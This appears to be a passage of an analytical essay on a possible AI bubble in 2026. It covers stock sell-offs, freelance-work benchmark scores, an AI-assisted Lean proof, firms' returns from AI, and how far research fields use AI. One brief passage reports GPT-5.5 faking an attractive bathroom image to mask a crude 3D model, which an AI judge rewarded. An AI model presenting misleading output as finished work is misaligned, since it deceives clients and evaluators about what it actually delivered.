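The first part of the chain was visible that autumn. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, set a record in early October, around the time the data-center firms withdrew their share sales. According to Institutional Investor, investors first moved into AI shares that seemed safer, such as chipmakers and then Amazon and Alphabet, and later sold those too. On November 2 the index closed more than 10% below its recent peak, for the third time in 2026. Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers said people were questioning their old assumption that "all money spent on artificial intelligence was well spent" (MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026)).

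Nvidia's shares fell 9.26% on November 5, cutting its market value by about $448 billion, as Puri (2026) reported in *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*. The shares were then 24% below their October record. Huang resigned the following week after reports about his personal conduct, so his resignation can't explain those losses.

The worst week ended on Friday, November 20, the day after Anthropic's record listing. The Nasdaq 100 fell 5.6% that day and 10.4% over the week, its worst week since March 2020, according to *Nasdaq 100 Briefly Slips Into a Bear Market* (Faisal, 2026). An index of chip companies lost 17.1%, its worst week since 2001, and Nvidia dropped 14% on Friday. During Friday's trading, the Nasdaq 100 was more than 20% below its record, the usual definition of a bear market, but the loss was slightly under 20% at the close, according to *Charlie Bilello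 Flags the Nasdaq 100's First Bear Market Since April 2025* (Lange, 2026).

Nvidia's board brought Huang back on Monday, November 23, and the shares rose 31%. AI shares fell again the next day. On Wednesday, November 25, the Nasdaq 100 was again 20% below its record during trading, and its companies had lost over $8.5 trillion of market value since the peak. Six chip companies accounted for more than 60% of the fall, and Nvidia alone for about 23%. Inflation data and new tariff proposals were also weighing on shares that day, according to *Stocks tumble as AI sell-off deepens, Fed's preferred inflation gauge rises* (Betz, 2026). Stocks recovered most of their early losses before the close, as ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* reported. The index had therefore reached the 20% threshold for a bear market twice during trading, but it seems to have avoided one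 by the usual standard, which uses closing prices.

The sell-off hurt AI much less than the $8.5 trillion drop in market value suggests. That drop is about 25 times what private investors put into AI companies in all of 2025, but the two figures measure different things. Market value is the latest share price multiplied by the number of existing shares, so a modest amount of selling can erase trillions without anyone withdrawing money from a laboratory or a data center.

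Nvidia's share price suggests roughly how much of its fall was due to Huang's resignation. According to Beating, Nvidia lost 46% of its value in seven weeks. If the shares bottomed just before Huang's return, the 31% jump left them about 29% below their record, close to the 24% they had lost before he resigned. This suggests that investors quickly reversed most of the damage from the change of leadership, and that the remaining loss reflects doubts about AI in general. The split is only approximate because other AI shares also jumped that Monday.

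Nvidia's revenue for the quarter was 103% higher than a year earlier, even though its shares lost 26% in November up to the 28th, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026). The revenue growth rules out a collapse in chip demand before the quarter ended. It can't rule out a fall in 2027, because the quarter ended on October 25, before most of the sell-off, and customers had presumably ordered those chips well in advance.

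Anthropic's shares have moved too much to give a clear signal. They sold for $83 in the offering and rose 17% on the first day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), then fell below $83 on November 24. By December 4 they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), so investors were evidently not rejecting every AI company. The listing also let the public invest in a very large "pure play", one of the four conditions that Goldfarb and Kirsch associate with bubbles.

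US stocks rebounded in the last days of November. Troise (2026), in *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*, called the week ending November 27 the US market's strongest in more than a year. But the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite, a broader index than the Nasdaq 100, were on course for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). On December 1 the Composite rose again, to 24,800.

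It then fell 2.37% on Friday, December 4, the latest trading day, to 24,187. Nvidia lost 7.81%, and Oracle reached its lowest price in more than three years. The Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) attributes the drops to doubts about whether AI can earn enough to justify the spending, made worse by news of OpenAI's missed target. CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents them out, was down 12% an hour before the close. In Tokyo, SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in one day. But more S&P 500 companies rose than fell, so investors were selling AI in particular.

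Nvidia also missed the deadline for its quarterly report that day because of weaknesses in its internal controls, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026). Since November 8, its board has been reviewing undisclosed links between senior executives and former executives of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Nvidia knows of no misstatement in its past accounts and expects to file within five days. These problems don't concern demand for AI, but a market that depends so heavily on one supplier can fall because of that supplier's internal troubles. Lenders may react before they know whether the cause is the supplier or weaker demand for AI.

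After all this, the Composite was about 7% above its November 20 close and roughly 12% below its October high.

### Official warnings and the investors' reply

Beating counted 58 public warnings about an AI bubble from central banks, international organizations and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, compared with fewer than ten in the ten years before. The increase shows how widespread the worry has become, but it is little help in predicting when a collapse might come, since warnings become more common as prices rise.

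One of the more careful warnings came on August 17, 2026, about seven weeks before the peak, in a blog post by economists at the European Central Bank. *European Central Bank Warns That AI Crash Is Looming* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the post's two explanations for high share prices. In the "rational view", shares are valuable because nobody knows how much AI will raise productivity and the gains could be enormous. In the "behavioral view", investors are overconfident. The economists conclude that both views "imply a boom followed by a correction" at some point, and that the fall could be faster and deeper if overconfidence is to blame. They also warn that an American crash would affect Europe.

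Rational investors can cause a crash simply by revising their expectations. Suppose a company will be worth $11 trillion if AI transforms the economy and $1 trillion if it doesn't, and investors give the transformation a 20% chance. The company is then worth 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 1 = $3 trillion. If investors lower the chance to 10%, the company's value falls by a third, to $2 trillion, even though its earnings haven't changed.

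The economists' forecast is hard to prove wrong because it has no date, and shares in any new technology are likely to fall at some point. The post is also about share prices and their effect on the economy, so it isn't a forecast of an AI winter.

Brad Conger, chief investment officer of Hirtle & Co., told Institutional Investor on November 24 that he didn't think "a single fundamental part of the story" had changed for AI capital expenditure. But he also believes that "mania and animal spirits" had driven the original frenzy, and that the money going into AI needs "heroic assumptions" about future revenue. If he is right, unchanged fundamentals are little reassurance, because they never justified the October prices.

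O'Brien, of the Wyoming pension fund, makes a better argument. He sees no AI bubble yet because rents for old chips are rising, a sign of strong demand. Rents are better evidence of demand than share prices, since people rent chips to use them but may buy shares only to resell them for more. If there were far too many data centers, old chips would be the first to go unused, and their rents would be falling.

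Many of the renters, however, are AI companies spending investors' money, which weakens this evidence. Demand from a startup looks the same as demand from a profitable bank until the startup fails to raise more money. O'Brien doesn't claim to know what AI shares are worth. He thinks nobody can tell when AI will produce real economic value, and he expects share prices to keep swinging.

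## Is today's AI falling short of what was promised?

AI systems have improved faster than many forecasters expected, but most companies report little or no gain from using them so far, and the independent laboratories are not yet steadily profitable. A system can do its task well and still not earn back what its buyer or maker spent on it, as many owners of expert systems found in the 1980s.

### Paid freelance work

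The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best available test of whether AI can do work that somebody would pay for. It contains 240 projects, mostly jobs that freelancers had already done, such as animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the brief and the client's files and works alone. Three people compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Of the 240 projects, 230 are private so that developers can't train on them.

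In October 2025 Manus, the best of six agents, scored 2.5%. It completed projects worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mainly on the cheaper ones. Nearly half of all the agents' submissions were of poor quality, and more than a third were incomplete. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

| Date | Best model so far | Score |
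|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some of the rise comes from giving the agents more time and better tools, but better models probably account for most of it. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had an hour per project and little useful software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticized their drafts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an early round of these upgrades. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also lists the previous version, Fable 5.1, at 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

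A score of 41.3% still means that the best model fails on almost six projects in ten. Whether that is useful depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a customer lets the AI try first and hires a freelancer for $200 if it fails. At a success rate of 2.5%, the customer avoids $5 of freelance fees per project on average. At 41.3% the figure is about $83, which has to cover both the AI's attempt and the time someone spends checking it. In July the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. At that price the customer would lose money on a $200 project, but on one that costs $633, the average in the index, about $111 would be left to pay for checking. (This assumes that expensive projects are as likely to succeed as cheap ones. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall on projects that take people longer.)

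The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, as well as programming that evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser, a kind of work AI does comparatively well. Brand and Burnham compare it with GDPval, an OpenAI test made up mostly of research and writing tasks from 44 occupations. In February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat the human professional on 74% of GDPval tasks, while no model scored more than about 4% on the index. Both tests give the AI a clear, self-contained task, whereas an employee often has to find out what the task is. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even near-perfect scores would change how people do their jobs without replacing whole professions. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking.

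### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. It is one of the Millennium problems, a group of prize problems in mathematics. Few people expected a proof so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. A panel of people with strong forecasting records had estimated a 10% chance that anyone would solve a Millennium problem by the end of the year.

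The proof is 17 million lines long, too long to check by hand. But Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several independently written programs accepted the proof.

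Ordinary work has no such checker. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the index's human judges with an AI judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while people had given it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. An AI working on a proof can try thousands of ideas because a computer can reject the bad ones, but a client has to look at every floor plan. Williams raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

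Even so, this is much better evidence of ability than the 1954 Georgetown translation demonstration, whose makers had picked the sentences in advance. Mathematicians were trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis long before computers existed, and the index tests agents on projects their developers have never seen.

### What companies get for their money

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), by economists at several central banks and universities, is the most informative of the recent surveys of companies' returns from AI. It asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI at their own firms. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Assuming only firms that used AI could have noticed an effect, roughly one in seven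 of those firms did.

Light use might explain much of this. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if it doubled their speed during those hours, they would gain less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Their staff may use it more. Executives might also overlook a real gain of 1% or 2%. Most of the three years also passed before models could finish a long project alone. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

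A much bleaker figure had become famous in August 2025, when many journalists, including Lichtenberg (2025) in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, reported an MIT finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had failed to produce a return. The MIT report, *The GenAI Divide*, drew on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and about 300 publicly announced projects, none of which was a random sample of companies. Its figures for specialized AI tools can also be read less pessimistically. About 60% of organizations had evaluated such a tool, 20% had reached a pilot, and 5% had put one into regular use. The 5% is a share of all the organizations, most of which never ran a pilot. About a quarter of those that did went on to use the tool regularly. The report also gives no comparable failure rate for pilots of ordinary software, so it is unclear how bad a 95% rate would be.

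Controlled studies measure performance rather than relying on people's impressions, but they cover only particular jobs. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and beginners gained the most. In early 2025, the research group METR ran a randomized experiment with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Coding tools have improved too much since then to apply the 19% figure to current ones, but the programmers' mistake is still a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own gains.

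More recent surveys suggest that large companies are finding uses for AI and small ones mostly aren't. The consulting firm McKinsey's yearly survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organizations the figure stayed at 22%. McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it has some interest in finding progress. Nearly a third of respondents said their organizations had decided not to buy some piece of software because AI coding tools let them build it themselves. This is the survey's most persuasive result, since it concerns a decision that companies had already made. Building the software themselves saves these companies money, but it reduces the revenue of other software companies.

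Reports published in the autumn give conflicting accounts. Hale (2026), in *'The progress is real'*, described a study by the consulting firm Deloitte in which some companies were finally seeing a return but could not tell which projects had produced it. A week later, Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reported that executives believed most companies had given workers AI tools but had not figured out what to do next.

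In October, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo claimed that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside the technology industry, and that there was no sign of faster productivity growth (Slashdot, *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says*, 2026). The economist also warned that mainstream companies were cutting back on AI spending (Moore, *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms*, 2026).

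Flat profits are weaker evidence against AI than they seem, because when every firm in an industry adopts the same tool, competition can force them to pass the savings on to customers. That wouldn't explain a lack of productivity growth, but an early gain could easily be too small to notice in national statistics. If AI made firms that produce a tenth of the economy's output 10% more productive over three years, total productivity would rise by about 0.3% a year, well within its normal variation. A cut in firms' spending on AI would be more worrying than flat profits or slow productivity growth, since it would mean that they had lost patience before any gains became visible.

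AI clearly helps with some jobs, and a minority of companies can identify a benefit. But none of the surveys comes close to showing that the typical buyer has earned its money back.

### Lower prices and thinner margins

Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.1 had cost $10 and $50, so customers got a much better model for 20% less.

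Lower prices attract more use, but use has to grow a lot to make up for a thinner margin. The example below uses invented costs for a laboratory that cuts its price from $10 to $8.

| | Before the cut | After, same cost | After, cost also down 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10.00 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Cost of producing them | $6.00 | $6.00 | $4.80 |
| Left over | $4.00 | $2.00 | $3.20 |
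| Extra use needed to earn the same amount | | 100% | 25% |

In the middle column, use would grow by 50% and revenue by a fifth, but the laboratory would have 25% less left over. Whether profits shrink like this depends on whether costs fall as fast as prices, and laboratories don't publish enough for outsiders to tell. Fable 5.2 writes up to 30% faster than its predecessor, so Anthropic may be able to produce more text with the same chips.

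The money left over also has to pay for developing the model. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) cites a report that the Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop. At $2 per million tokens, a laboratory would have to sell 5,000 trillion tokens, or 2,500 trillion at $4, to recover that sum before a competitor's better model takes its customers.

Customers' bills can rise even while token prices fall, because agents use far more tokens than chatbots do. Fable 5.2 can direct more than a thousand subordinate agents on one job. Higher bills help the laboratories as long as customers think the results are worth it. But McKinsey's respondents were already struggling with the cost of AI in August, and a company that can't identify its return has an obvious reason to cut its AI spending.

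### The skeptics' case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of generative AI, predicted this squeeze on profits in 2023. He argued that laboratories were using similar methods and data, so none could stay ahead for long, and competition would push prices down until little profit remained. In November 2026 Marcus could reasonably say that prices had fallen, competition had grown and profits were still hard to find. By Marcus's account, OpenAI and Anthropic had never been demonstrably profitable, except for one subsidized quarter at Anthropic.

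The reply is that losses during fast growth don't prove that a business can't work. Anthropic's operations came close to breaking even in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's losses exceeded its revenue. Marcus also concedes that high valuations lasted much longer than expected. The prediction about prices has held up well, and it was more specific than forecasting a collapse every year, which would eventually prove right.

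Marcus's second argument is that language models are too unreliable to be worth what they cost, and that the studies of poor returns confirm it. Fable 5.2's failure on most freelance projects supports this. Some of the other evidence is weak. For example, Marcus writes that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code turned out to have caused a large Microsoft outage, but that isn't evidence that it did.

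Executives instead blame the poor returns on companies not having reorganized their work around the tools. If unreliability is the main obstacle, returns should rise soon after better models come out, whereas if the obstacle is organization, returns will lag behind the models by years, however good the models are. It is too early to tell which explanation is right, since the models that scored above 15% on the Remote Labor Index came out only in 2026.

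Reliability can also appear to improve suddenly. Suppose a project has 20 steps and a mistake in any one ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 92% of the time will finish 19% of its projects (0.92 multiplied by itself 20 times). At 96% per step, it will finish 44%. A modest improvement at each step could produce a jump about as large as the one from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. This is only a rough picture, because real agents can catch and correct some of their mistakes, but it suggests that a model that fails at most projects may not be years away from being dependable.

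The third dispute is about scaling, the practice of improving models by training them with more data and computing power. In Fortune (2025), Marcus argued that pure scaling had begun to stall in late 2024, and recalled how Sam Altman of OpenAI and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, had mocked earlier warnings that scaling would reach a limit. He also told Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’* that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". Many researchers had similar doubts. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly any mental task.

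Since then the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen about sixteenfold, so progress clearly hasn't stalled overall. That doesn't refute the narrower claim about pure scaling, because laboratories have added other methods, including agents that criticize each other's drafts, and mathematicians have paired models with programs that check proofs. The survey question was also about general intelligence, and an AI company can make money with much less. Backers pay for better systems and have little reason to care which method improves them. They would care if all the methods stopped working at once, but nothing in the 2026 results suggests that.

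### Similarities to the 1980s

The clearest similarity is that companies again bought the technology before they knew how to use it. On the 1984 panel, Roger Schank doubted that such customers would keep paying, while John McDermott thought they would. So far there is some evidence for both views. Large companies in McKinsey's survey are expanding their use of agents, but smaller organizations have stopped making progress.

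Language models, like expert systems, also need skilled people. Someone has to recognize a bad result, and that person is often the same expert whose time the company had hoped to save. Competition from cheaper products threatens today's AI laboratories somewhat as it ruined the makers of Lisp machines, but the cheaper product is now usually another AI model, so the money stays in the field.

The biggest difference between expert systems and language models is who pays for improvements. Each owner of an expert system had to pay to improve it, but when a laboratory releases a better language model, every customer can switch to it, often at a lower price. In this respect language models are closer to the relational databases that succeeded in the 1980s than to the expert systems that failed. DARPA gave up on self-driving vehicles in 1987, but Stanford HAI now describes them as having reached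 mass-scale deployment with promising early safety records.

Buyers today have good reason to think that waiting another year will help, whereas buyers in 1987 had little, so they are less likely to abandon AI altogether. Companies that borrowed money expecting quick returns are still at risk. If the executives' forecast of a 1.4% productivity gain came true across the whole US economy, it would be worth about 1.4% of GDP a year. Beating estimates that capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta equals 2.44% of US GDP, and customers will pay them only part of what they gain. Foreign customers also pay for those data centers, and executives who answered before the best models came out may have guessed too low. But if they guessed about right, the industry is building too much of something that works, which is closer to what happened with railways than with expert systems.

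## How far has AI spread into other research fields?

Researchers in nearly every field now use AI, but in most fields only a small minority of studies use it as a method. Among 2024 works whose abstracts describe a method, the share that used AI was 23.5% in computer science, about 10% in neuroscience and less than 1% in education. These figures exclude the use of chatbots to help write papers, which far more researchers do.

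Researchers have to publish their methods, so their use of AI is in one respect easier to measure than that of companies, which can keep it private.

### Mentions and use

The simplest way to measure the spread is to search titles and abstracts for terms such as "machine learning". This overstates AI adoption, meaning the use of AI as a research method, because it also counts papers that only discuss AI, such as an essay on the ethics of chatbots. Jedlička (2026) notes in *Quo Vadis?* that publications on generative AI have grown especially fast in the social sciences, psychology, education and the arts, where researchers study AI's effects on society. Yet education and the arts are among the fields that use AI least.

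The gap between how many papers cite a language model and how many use one can be large. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, collected 108,514 papers that cite at least one of 62 language models. Only 22,504 of them, about a fifth, used the model to produce a result, and the rest cited it as background. The true share is probably higher, because the program that sorted the citations caught only 57.6% of the sentences that described real use, but even a generous correction would leave most of the papers citing the model only as background.

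### Sorting 227 million works

Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, made the largest attempt to separate use from mention. They took about 227 million articles, books, dissertations and preprints from OpenAlex, a free catalog of scholarly work, covering 46 fields from 1960 to 2024. A language model then processed each abstract in two steps:

1. It copied out, word for word, the sentences that described the study's methods.
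2. Given only those sentences, it listed the methods and answered whether any of them was AI.

The first step is meant to remove passing mentions of AI. Suppose an abstract reads, "Machine learning is changing medicine. We interviewed 40 nurses about it." A keyword search would count this as an AI paper. The two-step method should keep only the second sentence and find no AI in it. Castro-Torres and colleagues also calculated adoption as a share of works that report some method. This leaves out essays and pure theory, which had little opportunity to use AI.

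To check the results, five coders labeled 911 abstracts, with three coders reading each one. By the labels they agreed on, 83% of the abstracts the model marked as AI did use AI, and the model found 96.2% of all the abstracts that did. These figures rose to 85.8% and 97.9% after the coders reconciled their labels with the model's, but that is a weaker test because the model's answers had influenced the labels. The task is also hard for people, and the coders agreed with one another on what counted as AI only about three-quarters of the time.

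Castro-Torres and colleagues argue that they are unlikely to have overestimated adoption, because the model missed AI in 6.7% of cases and wrongly reported it in only 0.88%. But the accuracy figures imply more false alarms than misses. Swapping the two percentages would resolve the contradiction, so they were probably mixed up.

It matters less than it seems to, because the test sample contained far more AI than the full collection does. If the model marks 50 of 1,000 works that report a method as AI, about 7 or 8 of those marks would be wrong. But if just 1% of the other 950 were also AI, the model would have missed 9 or 10, and the two kinds of error would roughly cancel out.

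A larger problem is that many abstracts don't mention all of a study's methods. Castro-Torres and colleagues ran a similar analysis on the full text of 347,522 articles from PLOS ONE and found AI methods in 7.6% of them, compared with 2.1% when they used only the abstracts. The 7.6% figure may be too high for science as a whole, because PLOS ONE publishes mostly quantitative work and nobody checked the full-text labels by hand. Still, actual adoption is probably well above what the abstracts show.

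Counting abstracts probably also overstates how fast adoption has grown. The share of PLOS ONE articles with AI in the abstract rose about fourfold, from 1.1% in the years up to 2019 to 4.6% in 2020 to 2024. Over the same periods, the share with AI in the full text slightly more than doubled, from 5.6% to 12.4%. Some of the growth in abstract mentions therefore comes from researchers putting AI in the abstract when they would once have left it in the methods section.

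### Adoption by field

In the physical sciences and engineering, AI adoption began rising steadily in the late 1980s, as the AI winter was setting in, and reached about 1% during the 1990s. Other fields followed more slowly. From about 2015, adoption grew exponentially in almost every field. Mathematics was the clearest exception, though the data don't cover the most recent AI work there.

| Domain | AI adoption in 2024 | Leading field | Fields with low adoption |
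|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 10.7% | Computer science, 23.5% | Chemistry and materials science, though above most fields in other domains |
| Life sciences | 4.4% | Neuroscience, 10% | Ecology; agricultural and biological sciences (both under 1%) |
| Health sciences | 3.8% | Cardiology, 5.4% | Most other fields, at 3–4% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.8% | Business, management and accounting, 5.7% | Education; arts and humanities (both under 1%) |

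These are percentages of works whose abstracts report a method, which made up only about half of all works in 2024. As a share of everything published, the 10.7% for the physical sciences and engineering would be about 5%. That domain includes computer science, which raises its average, so the figure is a poor guide to a typical physics or chemistry department.

Growth rates can be misleading where adoption started near zero. The share of arts and humanities works that use AI grew twelvefold between 2005 and 2024 but is still below 1%. In control and systems engineering, which designs things like autopilots and factory controls, the share grew less than threefold. But that field adopted AI early and has the second-highest share of all 46 fields.

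AI-based research is also geographically widespread. Rich countries publish the most of it per person, but Castro-Torres and colleagues found that it makes up the largest share of national research in a belt of mostly poorer countries, notably India, that runs from Indonesia to Algeria.

### Popular topics, citations and retractions

Within a field, AI-based work clusters in a few topics. In most fields, the share of works on the five most common topics is about 20 percentage points higher among AI-based works than among other works. Almost 75% of AI-based works cite at least one computer science publication, compared with less than 30% of the rest. Between a third and a half of AI-based works also report using linear models, such as ordinary regression, compared with about a quarter of works that use other methods.

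Castro-Torres and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet changed how most fields do research. The clustering supports this, but the other two findings are weaker evidence. A paper that uses a computer science method will normally cite the method's source. Running a regression alongside a neural network is often good practice because it shows whether the more complicated method was worth using.

AI-based works are more likely to get cited. In every field except education, more than half of them were cited within three years. Castro-Torres and colleagues call this advantage "unwarranted", but citation counts alone aren't enough to judge whether the papers deserved the attention.

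AI-based works also have higher retraction rates in many fields. In dentistry, journals retracted 0.92 of every 1,000 AI-based works, compared with 0.44 of the others. The gap was largest in education, at 12.3 per 1,000. In the physical sciences and engineering, AI-based works had the highest retraction rate in only four of 17 fields. The problem seems worst in fields that use AI methods but don't develop them, perhaps because fewer reviewers there can recognize bad AI work. Greater scrutiny of popular papers may also contribute to the gap, though it remains when Castro-Torres and colleagues look only at cited works.

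### Why other studies get different totals

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, later published in Nature) found that only 0.75% of papers used AI, or 310,957 out of 41.3 million. Much of the difference arises because the total includes all papers in six natural sciences since 1980, including decades when hardly anyone used AI, and excludes computer science and mathematics.

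Hao and colleagues' classifier also measures something slightly different. They trained it on titles and abstracts, using papers from AI journals and conferences as positive examples, so it should be better at identifying a biology paper that reads like AI research than one in which AI handled a minor step. Experts who labeled 1,320 papers mostly agreed with the classifier, but they too were judging whether each was "an AI paper".

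Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, identified 697,551 papers that used AI between 2004 and 2024. They searched for keywords, then removed false matches and papers that only discussed AI. AI papers make up 61.9% of their final dataset, which overstates adoption because they kept only a 2% random sample of the non-AI papers for comparison. After filtering, that sample contained 430,165 papers. If those are 2% of all non-AI papers, the full number is about 21.5 million, and roughly 3% of all papers used AI.

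An earlier study by the same team, *Rise of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2024), used keywords to count about 14,400 papers on generative AI and 1.4 million on other AI from 2017 to 2023. That is twice as many papers in seven years as the later study found in 21. The totals aren't directly comparable, because the later study excluded preprints and papers that only discuss AI.

| Study | What it counts | Out of | Share |
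|---|---|---|---|
| Castro-Torres and colleagues | AI methods in abstracts | Works reporting a method, 2024 | 2.8–10.7%, by domain |
| Hao and colleagues | Titles and abstracts that a classifier recognizes as AI | Papers in six natural sciences, 1980–2025 | 0.75% |
| Ding and colleagues | AI keywords, filtered for actual use | Journal and conference papers, 2004–2024 | About 3% (estimated from their sample) |
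| Stanford HAI | AI-related publications | Natural science publications, 2025 | 6.8% |

Stanford HAI counted about 80,150 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, up 26% in a year. It describes them as papers that mention AI, so the count is closer to a measure of attention than of use. Tan, Chen and Bu (2026), in *Translating AI into scientific impact*, instead look at whether a paper cites any AI research, which would include a history of AI written without using AI.

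Researchers also disagree about which methods are AI. Hao and colleagues list principal component analysis, a way of summarizing many measurements with a few numbers, among the most common AI methods in natural science. Castro-Torres and colleagues list it as an ordinary statistical method. A definition broad enough to include it makes AI look older and more widespread.

### More citations, fewer topics

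Hao and colleagues found that natural scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as others, receive 4.84 times as many citations, and become project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Physicists who use AI receive 183 citations a year, compared with 51 for those who don't, according to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026).

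AI itself probably accounts for only part of this advantage. Hao and colleagues count anyone who has published at least one AI paper as an AI scientist, and prolific scientists have more chances to publish one. If every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, a scientist with five papers would have a 5% chance of qualifying, and one with 50 papers a 39% chance. The advantage persists when Hao and colleagues compare scientists with similar early careers, which strengthens the case that AI contributes, but those scientists could still differ in ambition and access to money.

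Across science as a whole, they found that AI papers covered a narrower range of topics than other papers. They used a language model to map each paper to a point in a space where similar papers are close together, then measured how far random batches of papers spread out. Batches of AI papers spread out 4.63% less than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI work were also 22% less likely to cite one another. Topics with plenty of data attracted the most AI research, while a topic's popularity and funding made almost no difference.

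A contraction of under 5% is modest, and similarity between papers can have mundane causes. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2.5 million full texts in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*. Biomedical papers initially appeared to become much more alike after 2022, but most of the change came from standard passages about licensing, data and authors' contributions. Computer science papers did converge, but that trend was well under way before ChatGPT.

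Ding and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth of their field for novelty, measured by whether they cite combinations of journals that rarely appear together. Part of this difference is built into the measure, since a soil scientist who uses a neural network will cite both soil and computer science journals. The two findings are compatible, because each paper can connect distant literatures while researchers as a group crowd into the topics with the best data.

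### What researchers depend on

Adoption figures combine all uses of AI, although some would be much harder to give up than others. A field might rely on a specialist model trained on its own data, a statistical tool that long predates the current boom, or a general-purpose chatbot rented from a company.

AlphaFold, a specialist model, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A biologist who wanted to know where a drug might attach to an unfamiliar protein used to need slow laboratory work to find its shape, such as growing crystals of the protein and studying them with X-rays. Now the biologist can enter the protein's sequence of building blocks, and AlphaFold predicts the shape from patterns in structures that laboratories have already solved. The biologist then picks a promising site and tests the drug there. The research could continue without the model, but each protein would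 take far longer.

Weather forecasters also rely on specialist models. According to Stanford HAI, several are now in operational use, including at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and one can produce a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes. Most AI models for science come from universities and government laboratories, unlike the general-purpose models behind the boom, although companies lead the development of weather models and Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold.

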